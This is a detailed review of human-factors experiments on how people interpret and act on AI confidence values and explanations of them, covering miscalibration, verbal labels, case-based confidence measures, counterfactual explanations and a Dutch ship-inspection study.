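Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence values are too high or too low. They paid 126 people online to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw a simulated AI's choice with a confidence percentage and a coloured bar, and then chose again. People working alone got 65.1% of the photographs right.

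The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. Its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest, and individual values varied by up to 15 points around the average. The AI in the 70% group was therefore calibrated only on average, a weaker standard than the usual definition of calibration.

After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Only 26.2% of those with the overconfident AI and 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most participants called the AI well calibrated.

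These low figures suggest that people assume by default that a confidence value is accurate. They don't show that people were unobservant, because people had almost nothing to observe except how often the AI agreed with them. Even feedback would have been weak evidence, because the AI got seven of the ten practice photographs right, and a system that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

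Participants then classified 30 more photographs, again without feedback. In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 other people before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they had understood. They also received feedback on each practice photograph and an overall score for the AI and themselves.

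| Not told / told | Average confidence 60% (too low) | Average confidence 70% (calibrated) | Average confidence 80% (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the values were too low or too high | 28.6% / 76.2% | – | 26.2% / 73.8% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 29.6% / 32.1% | 28.2% / 29.1% | 41.3% / 31.6% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 16.7% / 19.7% | 27.0% / 27.3% | 26.8% / 19.6% |
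| Gain in accuracy over first answers (percentage points) | 6.5 / 7.0 | 11.9 / 12.5 | 7.2 / 8.0 |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | 5.0 / 4.4 | 5.2 / 5.0 | 5.2 / 4.4 |

The rates for right answers look low because they apparently include photographs where people had already picked the right city and had nothing to switch.

Among people who were not told, those with the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers in 41.3% of cases, compared with 28.2% for the calibrated AI. Since nine of the AI's 30 answers were wrong, that is 3.7 mistaken switches per person instead of 2.5. Underconfidence reduced accuracy by a similar amount because people passed up good advice. If participants started at about 65% accuracy, the calibrated AI raised their accuracy to about 77%, better than the AI alone, while either kind of miscalibration left it at about 72%.

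The three groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a survey about trust would have missed the problem. The groups' behaviour also suggests that people respond to the level of the number and not only to how it varies. The values varied within the same range around each average, so someone who only compared the values with one another would have acted much the same in all three groups.

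### What happened when people were told

About three quarters of the participants in the second experiment identified the miscalibration. The rest got it wrong, although they had read the answer shortly before.

Telling people that the AI was miscalibrated did not help them decide better. Those who knew it was overconfident switched less often to both its wrong and its right answers, and their accuracy gain hardly changed. Those who knew it was underconfident trusted its predictions less than people who were not told, even though the message meant that the AI was better than its confidence values suggested. They also did not follow its predictions significantly more often. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and take overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

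The message itself may partly explain this result. It described the problem but not how to correct for it, and its example of overconfidence was an AI that is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. That gap is twice as large as the real one, so anyone who applied it would have read 80% as 60% and followed the AI too little. Participants could have worked out a better correction from the AI's practice score, but the results don't suggest that many did.

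The comparison between told and untold participants is weaker than the one among the three levels of confidence, because the two groups were in different experiments and the researchers randomized people only within each experiment. They also gave the announcement and the feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Still, a supplier who knows that a system is overconfident by ten points would do better to correct the values than to warn users about them.

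### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) expressed an AI's confidence in words instead of percentages. They gave 184 adult volunteers from the general public 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After each attempt, participants saw the answer of a simulated AI that was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. People in an earlier trial had got about 26% right, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

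People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with calibrated labels. With miscalibrated labels, it rose by 2 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They counted a label as calibrated if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong one with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if the reverse was true. By that standard, even a perfectly calibrated system produces miscalibrated labels, since ten of every 100 answers marked 90% are wrong. The experiment therefore compares cases where the confidence level happened to match whether the answer was right with cases where it didn't, rather than a good system with a bad one. So the 18-point difference is not what a supplier could expect to gain by calibrating a product.

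The results are stronger evidence that people follow such labels even when they are nearly worthless. The labels correctly indicated whether the AI was right on eight puzzles and were misleading on seven (the other five had medium confidence), so a participant who noticed this would have ignored them. But participants who first answered wrongly and then received correct advice mostly took it if the label showed high confidence, and mostly kept their wrong answer if it showed only slight confidence. Participants were also more inclined to give up a right answer for a wrong one when the label showed high confidence.

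Participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when its labels were calibrated (2.21 versus 2.09 out of 4). The researchers take this as a hint that people sensed the difference in calibration. But the two kinds of label came with different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the puzzles. The gap in ratings between high and low confidence was much larger (2.48 versus 1.87).

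### Monitoring images

Two experiments used tasks closer to monitoring and control-room work, although neither tested operators. Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, had 130 crowd workers check labels on pictures of cats and dogs. They saw 15 pictures at a time and had 15 seconds to correct the labels, about three of which were wrong. A green border meant confidence of 80% or more, and a yellow one meant less. Participants started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every wrong label that remained. Someone who approved everything would have lost about $7.50 over ten rounds.

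Half the conditions used a calibrated model, and the other half used one that showed high confidence whether or not it was right. Afterwards, participants described in their own words how they had worked. Those with the calibrated model mentioned the colours more often and were less likely to say that they had checked every picture by hand. One wrote of "burning through my bonus" before deciding to look only at pictures with yellow borders. Another reported that the model was right about 95% of the time when the border was green and wrong 95% of the time when it was yellow.

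With one second per picture, checking only the yellow borders is a good strategy if most of the errors are there. But participants could learn this strategy from the results and bonus shown after each round, without knowing what the 80% cut-off meant or that the colours were related to probability. If the developers had raised the cut-off to 95%, many more borders would have turned yellow, and someone who had learnt that yellow means "wrong" would have distrusted many correct labels.

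Meyers and colleagues analysed only these written answers, and one answer could count under several headings. They did not test the differences for statistical significance. However, they cite an earlier analysis from the same project in which people performed better with the calibrated model.

### Choosing uninhabited vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, recruited 131 undergraduates in Australia. In each of 200 missions, the students had 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also displayed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learnt in training that recommendations with these labels were right 90% and 60%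 of the time, respectively, which was accurate. All participants received feedback after every mission.

The confidence labels had no overall effect, although the students who had them clearly used them. Students with and without the labels accepted almost the same share of correct recommendations (89% and 88%) and rejected almost the same share of wrong ones (72% and 73%).

| Students who saw confidence labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
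|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Right decisions overall (calculated from the averages) | 82% | 88% |
| Right decisions if they had accepted every recommendation | 60% | 90% |

When advice was labeled "highly confident", students accepted more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, which helped them in some cases and hurt them in others. They would have done slightly better by accepting all the advice with this label. When advice was labeled "somewhat confident", checking it was well worth the effort. But students were already good at checking and had time for it, so the label could do little to improve their results.

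Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that confidence labels help more when people have a second task and can't check everything. They point to experiments in which graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than a single alarm for people who also had other work. The cat and dog task fits this idea. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, from 2017 and 2019, people judged whether there were more blue or orange dots with the help of an aid. Showing them how certain the aid was, as a rating, a percentage or odds, did not help them use it better.

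The researchers also varied how much of its reasoning the aid showed. When it showed more, students accepted more of the correct recommendations (91% instead of about 86%) but rejected hardly any more of the wrong ones. A low confidence label did not lead them to use the reasoning better.

### The pilots' rule

Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which McGuirl and Sarter gave professional pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of those who saw it said they simply rejected any advice that came with low confidence.

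That rule worked because the aid was right on only 25% of the low-confidence cases. The students' aid was right on 60% of the cases marked "somewhat confident", so anyone who rejected all of those recommendations would have been right only 40% of the time. A pilot who applied the same rule to the students' aid would therefore make bad decisions. Reading a calibrated number would prevent this, because 25% and 60% call for different responses even if both systems label them "low".

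### When the screen shows no number

People form an impression of how sure a system is even when it doesn't show them a number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were right. Each participant judged answers to 40 exam or trivia questions. Participants saw the models' wording, but not the probability that each model had assigned to its answer.

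The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to compare how well readers' ratings and the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' ratings scored 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors, but very little of it reached the readers.

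People also overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the exam questions. The choice of questions may have contributed, because the researchers picked them to cover low and high confidence about evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to chatbots that do better on everyday questions would naturally have guessed too high. But the choice of questions would not explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

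Another group of participants saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The wording strongly affected how much people believed the answers, and so did the length, with long explanations trusted more than short ones and short ones more than none. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (0.54) than with none (0.57). Long explanations therefore lead people to overestimate the system. They might also lead people to overrate their own understanding, but Steyvers and colleagues did not test that.

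When the researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth. For the exam questions, participants had also chosen their own answers after reading the model's, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The condition $h > p$ applies here too, since a warning that the model may be wrong doesn't much help someone who doesn't know the subject. The models in this study are also old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently.

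*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) examined systems that don't display their confidence. In seven experiments with a total of about 500 participants, people watched a person or an AI make simple choices and rated how confident each seemed. They rated the AI as more confident even when it behaved exactly as the person did. Colombatto and Fleming found the same effect for general-knowledge questions and a weaker one for judging emotions. They traced the effect to what participants already believed about the AI's abilities.

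People can think an AI is confident without trusting it, just as they can think a person is very sure of himself and wrong. If they have good reason to think an AI is better at a task, they can reasonably assume that it is also surer. But some of the cues people use to judge confidence are doubtful. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants took quick answers as a sign of confidence. That often works with people, who tend to hesitate when unsure, but a fast computer can give right and wrong answers equally quickly. A supplier who hides a badly calibrated confidence value may therefore leave operators to estimate confidence from the speed and length of the answers, which could be worse.

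### Feedback, puzzles and paid volunteers

The experiments differ from high-risk work, and from one another, in ways that affect how far the results apply.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72 crowd workers | 16–17% in the model's own test | After every case |
| Li and colleagues | 252 online volunteers | 30% | Only in practice, and only in the second experiment |
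| Fregosi and colleagues | 184 members of the public | 50% | None described |
| Meyers and colleagues | 130 crowd workers | About 20% | After every round |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 131 undergraduates | 25% | After every mission |
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 online volunteers | 37–50% | None described |

Prompt feedback is probably the most important difference between these experiments and real work. It lets people learn how to respond to a cue such as a yellow border even if they don't know what it means. On the job, operators often learn outcomes late or not at all, and noticing miscalibration takes even longer. An operator would need to know the outcomes of roughly 80 similar cases to distinguish a system that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, because a ten-point gap is then about twice the standard error. Experiments with feedback therefore probably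 make people look better at using confidence values than they would be on the job.

The simulated systems also made many more mistakes than a hospital or a shipping company would probably accept. Someone who sees the AI fail in one case out of four is regularly reminded to check. Users of a system that fails once in 200 cases may learn from feedback that checking is a waste of time, and they could then be less prepared for the rare error that comes with 95% confidence.

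The logic puzzles and exam questions gave people little to judge the advice by except the label and the wording. Operators usually have more to go on, so they may depend less on the number. The vehicle experiment partly supports this, because students who could check the advice rejected most of the wrong recommendations even when the aid showed high confidence. But they still rejected fewer of them than when it showed only moderate confidence, so the label influenced them even though they could check.

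It is harder to say how the participants' motives matter. A mistake cost them a few cents or a little of their bonus and harmed nobody, whereas an operator may be held responsible for an injury. Li and colleagues expect people to be more conservative when the risks are high. A cautious operator would probably follow wrong advice less often, but might also reject correct advice more often if its confidence value is too low. On a ship, an operator might stay at his console unnecessarily, which would do little harm, but in a hospital, a nurse might dismiss a correct warning because the screen shows 55% confidence.

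## Experiments on explanations and displays of confidence

Warning users that a system's confidence values were too high or too low did not improve their decisions. Another approach is to explain where a value comes from or what would change it. Some researchers tested whether such explanations helped people describe or predict the value, and others tested whether they helped people make better decisions. Several also asked participants how useful or trustworthy the explanation seemed, and the answers often did not match participants' performance.

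### A confidence value calculated from past cases

Van der Waa and colleagues wanted a confidence value that the man at the positioning console could follow. Their measure, ICM, looks at the past cases in its memory and calculates what share of them, weighted by similarity, had the outcome that the agent now predicts:

$$C(x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i = A(x)} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

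Here $A(x)$ is the agent's prediction for the present situation $x$, $T_i$ is the outcome of past case $i$, and $d_i$ is that case's distance from the present one. The upper sum includes only the cases whose outcome matches the prediction. The designer chooses σ, which controls how quickly a case's influence falls with distance.

Suppose the memory contains five cases, σ is 1, and the agent now predicts that the ship will hold steady. All the figures are invented.

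| Past case | Distance | What the ship did | Weight | What the agent had predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Held steady | 0.88 | Steady (right) |
| 2 | 0.8 | Held steady | 0.73 | Drift (wrong) |
| 3 | 1.0 | Drifted | 0.61 | Steady (wrong) |
| 4 | 1.5 | Held steady | 0.32 | Steady (right) |
| 5 | 2.5 | Drifted | 0.04 | Steady (wrong) |

The weights add up to 2.58, and the three steady cases account for 1.93 of that, so the confidence value is 0.75. A simple count would give three out of five, or 0.60. The weighted value is higher because the two most similar cases were both steady.

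The calculation does not use the last column. Van der Waa and colleagues describe ICM as based on the errors a model made in the past, but the formula uses only what happened, not what the agent had predicted. If the software instead calculated how often the agent had been right in similar cases, with the same weights, the result would be 47%. Both numbers are informative, but an operator who hears that "the advice was right in three of five similar cases" will probably think the agent itself had been right three times, although in this example it was right only twice.

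The confidence value also depends heavily on the designer's choice of σ. Halving σ raises the value to 87%, because case 1 then dominates, while a very large σ lowers it to 60%. Designers can tune σ on cases with known outcomes, but an operator sees only the final percentage.

A more serious problem appears when nothing in the memory resembles the present situation. Suppose a tropical storm adds 4.5 to every distance in the table. All five cases are now poor guides, yet the confidence value rises from 75% to 94% because the nearest case outweighs the others more heavily. The formula divides by the total weight, so the result doesn't reflect how small all the weights have become. In a companion paper, the researchers write that confidence is "unknown or uniform" when there are no similar situations, depending on how designers present it. The formula doesn't produce that result by itself, so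 designers would have to add a rule that withholds the number when even the nearest case is too far away.

The contents of the memory can also distort the confidence value. The original version has a limited memory and gives priority to storing outcomes that are still rare in it, which keeps unusual events such as drifts available for comparison. But if drifts are then more common in the memory than on real voyages, the base-rate problem recurs, and advice that the ship will hold steady will look less certain than it is.

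### Four properties, and a weak test of accuracy

In a later version, van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, subtract the weight of the cases that contradict the advice instead of ignoring it:

$$C(x) = \frac{\text{weight of matching cases} - \text{weight of other cases}}{\text{total weight}}$$

The result runs from −1 to +1, and zero means the evidence is evenly balanced. The five cases above give (1.93 − 0.65) / 2.58, or 0.50. An operator used to percentages could easily read 0.50 as an even chance, although three quarters of the weighted evidence supports the advice.

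The researchers want such a measure to have four properties:

- accurate: it gives high confidence in correct advice and low confidence in incorrect advice
- predictable: it rises or falls steadily as evidence for or against the advice builds up
- transparent: users can understand the method
- explainable: the system can justify an individual value, for instance with past cases

The weights help make the measure predictable. If the software only counted the two nearest cases, the share in favour could fall from 100% to 50% as soon as a drift became one of the two. With gradual weights, the value changes smoothly as the weather changes.

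The researchers suggest a standard explanatory sentence that gives the confidence value, the number of similar cases, and how many of them support or contradict the advice. In the example, the operator would read that the system is 0.50 confident based on five cases, three for and two against. Those counts alone don't produce 0.50, so he would also need to see how similar each case was, which the researchers propose showing in charts.

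Their test of accuracy is lenient because it counts a value as accurate if it is zero or higher when the advice is right, or below zero when the advice is wrong. A value of 0.02 for correct advice therefore scores as well as 0.98. With an adjustment for measures that cannot go below zero, ICM did about as well on this test as the models' own confidence values on two public datasets, one of heart patients and one of handwritten digits. By the same standard, it was 87% accurate on the ship data. These results don't show that the values are calibrated, so an operator still wouldn't know whether advice marked 0.50 is right three times in four.

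The properties can also conflict. Distance is easy to explain when it means a difference in wind speed or wave height, but comparing photographs pixel by pixel captures little of what they show. A neural network can learn a better measure of similarity, but users then have to trust a comparison they cannot follow, which is the problem ICM is supposed to solve.

### Five operators at a simulated console

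Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018), in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, tried their measure, ICM, on five maritime professionals with no knowledge of machine learning. The participants first used a simulation of their workplace in which a virtual assistant gave predictions with confidence values. In an interview afterwards, they read about ICM, softmax scores, and a method in which a second model learns to predict when the first is right, and then saw three worked examples of each.

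At both stages, participants rated their own understanding of each method from 1 to 4 and explained the method in their own words. The interviewer and a machine-learning expert then rated the participants' understanding on the same scale. Few studies compare operators' perceived and actual understanding, and here, as is usual, participants overestimated how much they understood. All five thought they had at least a basic understanding of every method, but the interviewer and the expert disagreed with them about softmax and the second model. Participants had trouble with the idea that a model could learn something and store it as parameters.

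Participants understood ICM better, apparently because they could connect each value to past situations. All but one participant could follow the written description, and most could point out advantages and disadvantages in particular situations. However, the raters' scores are somewhat subjective, and the paper does not mention hiding from the raters which method the researchers had designed.

Participants overestimated how well they understood the way the values were calculated. The interviews did not test the separate question of what participants thought a value meant, or whether anyone made better decisions about leaving their post.

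Three of the five preferred the second model, the method they had explained least accurately. Nearly all of them thought it combined ICM with a probability. But when they had to explain a confidence value themselves, their reasoning resembled ICM. In the 2020 paper's somewhat different account of the interviews, operators preferred softmax after reading the descriptions but generally preferred ICM's explanations of particular values. The two papers may describe different moments in the interview. In both accounts, the method people understood best was not the one they chose.

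One reason, according to the 2020 paper, is that the operators considered confidence hard to estimate in their work, so they expected a good measure to be complicated and thought ICM too simple to be accurate. Their suspicion was understandable, since five similar days at sea are little evidence for a decision that could lead to deaths. But operators with this suspicion may choose a confidence measure they can't interpret if a supplier leaves the choice to them.

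Two of the five operators saw no use for a confidence value. They thought predictions should be correct or not appear on the screen. A threshold could hide the least certain predictions, but some of the remaining ones would still be wrong, and these two operators might then be less prepared for the errors.

### What drivers would like to know

The second user experiment recorded only preferences. Van der Waa and colleagues asked 40 crowd workers to imagine that they had owned a self-driving car for several years. In the scenario, the car advises them to switch on automatic driving on a familiar road and reports its confidence in this advice. Participants rated how important different kinds of information would be to them and ranked five versions of the message.

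Participants considered past experience with the car and forecasts of conditions ahead more important than understanding how the car calculated its confidence. They most liked messages that summarised past experience or described the current situation, with no significant difference between the two, and least liked a message without any explanation.

One version added a specific occasion when the advice had been wrong. Participants ranked it below the general summary, which the researchers tentatively attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The message was also longer, and some people may have wanted something quick to read in a car. The researchers nevertheless conclude that participants especially liked explanations that highlight specific experiences, which doesn't match the paper's own rankings. They sensibly advise against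 leaving out contradictory cases merely because people dislike them. A driver who never hears about the failures is unlikely to recognise the conditions in which they happen.

Participants wanted to know about the current situation even when the car's confidence was high and they said they trusted it. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that people want to form their own judgement. An operator may also find a description of current conditions easier to check than a percentage, because he can look out at the sea.

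### What would have changed the confidence

Instead of showing past cases, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, show what would have made a model more or less confident. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, theirs leaves the prediction as it is and alters only the confidence value. The user picks a threshold $T$, such as 45%, and a program searches for the altered case $x'$ that minimises

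$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_{1,w} + \lvert U(x') - T \rvert$$

The first term adds up the changes from the original case $x$, scaled by how much each feature usually varies, so that changes in age and working hours are comparable. The second term is the distance between the new confidence value $U(x')$ and the threshold. The program accepts a new case only if its confidence value is on the desired side of the threshold and the prediction stays the same.

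One example is a 63-year-old with a service job who works 12 hours a week. The model predicts an income below $50,000 with 57.8% confidence. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. If they worked in a skilled specialty, it would be 42.1%. The first method puts such alternatives side by side in a table. The second draws a graph of how the confidence value changes as one feature varies and everything else stays fixed. A table can show changes to several features at once, while a graph makes it easier to see a trend or find the highest value.

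Le and colleagues calculated confidence as the probability of the more likely class minus that of the other, so these percentages are not the chance that the prediction is right. With two classes, a confidence of 57.8% corresponds to a probability of 78.9%, since 78.9 − 21.1 = 57.8. The manager's 30.1% corresponds to 65%. A reader who takes 30.1% at face value would think the model was probably wrong, although its answer has almost twice the probability of the alternative. The paper's own introduction describes a confidence score as the chance that a prediction is correct. Explaining what changes the score can't help readers who misunderstand what it measures.

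### Predicting the model's confidence

Le and colleagues tested both methods in two studies with 90 American crowd workers each, one on incomes and one on whether employees would leave a company. In each study, 30 people saw tables, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanation. In each of ten questions, participants either picked which of three people the model would be most confident about or said they didn't have enough information. They gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and got zero for saying they didn't have enough information.

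Both kinds of explanation improved scores in both studies and also raised people's trust in the model. Participants understood tables and graphs about equally well. In the income study, they trusted the graphs more and found them more satisfying, but the employee study found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction.

The group without explanations saw only each person's details and the predicted class, not confidence values. Blind guessing would lose an average of one point per question, so "not enough information" was the best answer for anyone with no idea how the model worked. The other groups saw confidence values for similar people and could sometimes look up the answer. The studies therefore show that people can use this information, but not that an explanation adds anything to a plain confidence value. To test this, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that saw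 confidence values for individual cases without tables or graphs.

In the income study, Le and colleagues classified 64 errors in the reasons participants gave for wrong answers. Of these, 56 were reversals, in which participants chose the person with the lowest confidence instead of the highest or read a trend upside down. Le and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the model was predicting low income, so its confidence was highest for the people it rated most likely to be poor, and some participants may have confused high confidence with high earnings. An inspector could make the same mistake with "no defect, 95%" by taking the high number as a warning.

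In the employee study, many people assumed that confidence rises steadily with job level, because the levels were numbered. For one question, confidence was highest at level 2. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 errors on features like job level among people shown tables, and 21 of 27 among those shown graphs. Le and colleagues recommend labelling categories with words instead of numbers.

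Tables also led some participants to look for the nearest example instead of the trend. A lower daily rate of pay made the model more confident that an employee would leave. Asked to choose among rates of 200, 201 and 247, one participant picked 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the explanation, but the right answer was 200, the lowest. People seem to reason naturally from similar cases, which supports van der Waa's design but can mislead them when a model works differently.

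Other participants declined to answer because the explanation was about a sales representative and the question was about a laboratory technician. The researchers treat this as a limitation of the tables, since pay had the same effect for both jobs. But the participants could not have known this, and in many models the effect of pay would depend on the job. The same caution would be desirable in an inspector who receives an explanation of one ship and has to decide about another.

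### Ship inspectors in the Netherlands

The tests with crowd workers don't show whether explanations of confidence help people who know the subject. Bakker tested such explanations at the Dutch transport inspectorate for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Determine and explain confidence in predicting violations on inland ships* (2020). The inspectorate has to choose which of at least 5,000 inland ships to inspect. Of the 31 participants, 12 inspected inland ships, seven were inspectors in other fields, such as maritime transport, and 12 worked for the inspectorate's data laboratory. Bakker reports only the combined results for all 31, so the inspectors may have done better or worse than the averages.

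A random forest predicted whether each ship was in violation. Participants saw the prediction with either the model's probability or a confidence value from conformal prediction. This method checks how unusual the ship would be among past cases if it were in violation and if it were not. Confidence is high when the ship would be very unusual under the opposite answer to the one predicted. For example, if only 20% of comparable past cases would look as unusual under that opposite answer, the confidence value is 80%.

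A chart then showed how each fact about the ship had raised or lowered the number from its average. The chart used SHAP, a method that takes the difference between the ship's number and the average and divides it among all the facts in the model. Because the model had 252 facts, Bakker displayed only the ten with the most influence. Each participant judged ten ships with an explanation of the probability and ten others with an explanation of the confidence value, and said how useful the explanation was and how much they trusted their own decision. Inspectors had already visited all 30 ships in the study, so Bakker knew which decisions were right.

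| | Probability explained | Confidence explained |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Right predictions followed | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed (calculated from the error rates) | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Usefulness of the explanation, all ships (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.06 |
| Usefulness when the prediction was right | 3.19 | 2.90 |
| Usefulness when the prediction was wrong | 2.96 | 3.26 |
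| Trust in own decision (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.81 |

Explaining confidence instead of probability made no significant difference to decisions or trust. Participants would have done better by following every prediction, since the model was right about 20 of the 30 ships. But the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Bakker estimates that 196 participants would be needed to confirm an improvement of the size he found when he averaged the results by ship, from 57.9% to 61.9%.

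Participants followed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Neither explanation helped them much to tell the two apart, although people who know ships might have been expected to spot some of the errors. Participants had only the facts on the chart and could not look at the ship, as an inspector on the quay could have.

The usefulness ratings did differ significantly once Bakker separated right from wrong predictions. Participants found explanations of confidence more useful when the model was wrong and less useful when it was right. Bakker therefore suggests in his abstract that such explanations are particularly useful for problems where models are less accurate. But participants did not reject more of the wrong predictions when they saw these explanations. The statistical tests also treated the 310 ratings per version as independent, even though each person supplied ten of them,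 which can make chance differences look significant.

Participants' comments help to explain why the charts had so little effect. One saw no relation between the prediction and the factors behind it. Another found the fuel data hard to interpret because, for example, it showed how often a ship had refuelled at a certain hour but not at other hours. An inland-ship inspector sometimes recognised the ship from its details and relied on what he knew about it. According to Bakker, participants largely understood the difference between probability and confidence, but this did not affect their decisions.

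The confidence explanations contained more information about fuel and owners than the probability explanations did. That information helps determine how closely a ship resembles earlier ones, which isn't necessarily what an inspector looks for in a suspicious ship. Participants most often called the ship's type and the time since its last inspection useful, and these facts appeared more often in the probability explanations. A correct explanation of confidence can therefore include facts that have little to do with the user's decision.

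### Persuasion without information

A system can give people reasons to believe wrong outputs as readily as right ones, so its explanations may persuade people without informing them. Researchers can check this by comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice. An informative explanation should widen the gap between the two rates, whereas a merely persuasive one raises both.

In the ship study, the gap was 2.0 percentage points with explanations of probability and 2.6 with explanations of confidence. Agreement with the model rose slightly overall, from 73.3% to 75.6%. The explanations seem to have persuaded participants more than they informed them, but the differences are too small to establish either effect. Since everyone saw an explanation for every ship, the study also can't show whether participants would have followed fewer wrong predictions without one.

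Le and colleagues' results are open to the same objection. Their participants trusted the model more after learning what makes it confident, although they learnt nothing about how often it is right. They had some reason to consider it more predictable, which is useful, but a predictable model can still be wrong. If it always becomes more confident as pay falls, people can learn to anticipate its confidence even when pay has no effect on who leaves.

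Asking people whether an explanation helped does not reliably show whether it improved their decisions. Bakker compared the two versions for each of the 30 ships. Where participants found one version more useful, they generally also trusted their decisions more with that version (a correlation of 0.68). The correlation between perceived usefulness and correct decisions was 0.23, which could be due to chance.

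The objection applies less to explanations that show evidence against the output. A list of similar cases can include failures, and an operator who sees that the ship drifted on the most similar day has a reason to stay. This only works if designers keep such cases in the list, though the drivers in the online survey didn't like them.

### The system's record on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article about physicians' use of AI, reports a comparison of five ways to communicate a system's performance to 272 people. Stating the system's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, did not improve their decisions. They made better decisions when told how the system had performed on similar earlier cases, and this information was especially valuable when the system gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

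The record on similar cases shows differences that an overall figure hides, such as those between calm and heavy weather for the positioning agent. It can also show that a confidence value is badly calibrated, since "95% confident" looks much less convincing next to "right in six of the last ten cases like this".

Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* suggests that people learn how far to rely on a system through exposure to its performance rather than through explanations. Alternatively, the record of a system's performance may be useful because it requires little understanding. A nurse can see that a program has often failed with patients like hers without knowing how it works, and she may be right to say that she understands it no better than before.

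The record also differs from ICM, although both rely on similar cases. In the example with five past days at sea, ICM gave 75% because the most similar days had been steady, while the agent's weighted record was 47%. The comparison with 272 people is evidence for showing the record, so it doesn't directly support ICM.

A local record needs enough similar cases to be reliable. About a quarter of the time, a system that is right in 80% of cases of a certain kind will get three or fewer out of five such cases right. Including more cases makes the figure steadier, but the added cases will be less similar. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as similar, and an operator may disagree with them. A physician might consider two patients alike because they take the same drug, while the software compares patients by age and blood pressure.

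Someone must also find out how the earlier cases ended. The positioning agent can see within hours whether the ship drifted, but an inspectorate learns about violations only on ships it inspects. If inspectors mostly choose suspicious ships, the record will show how the system performs on those ships but not on the rest.

### Remedies compared

The table includes two earlier experiments, one on an explanatory note and one on warnings about miscalibration. Only the ship study, the experiment on warnings and the comparison of ways to communicate performance examined whether people's decisions became more accurate.

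| What people saw | Participants | What changed | What did not change or remained untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and examples of three confidence measures, including ICM (van der Waa and colleagues, 2018) | 5 maritime professionals | They understood ICM best, according to two raters | Most preferred another measure; decisions untested |
| A car's confidence with different explanations (van der Waa and colleagues, 2020) | 40 crowd workers | They preferred summaries of past experience or the current situation to no explanation | Understanding and decisions untested |
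| Tables or graphs of what would change the confidence (Le and colleagues) | 180 crowd workers | They predicted the model's confidence better and trusted it more | Decisions untested; no comparison with plain confidence values |
| Facts behind the confidence value instead of the probability (Bakker) | 31 inspectorate staff, 19 of them inspectors | Usefulness ratings rose for wrong predictions and fell for right ones | No significant change in decisions or trust |
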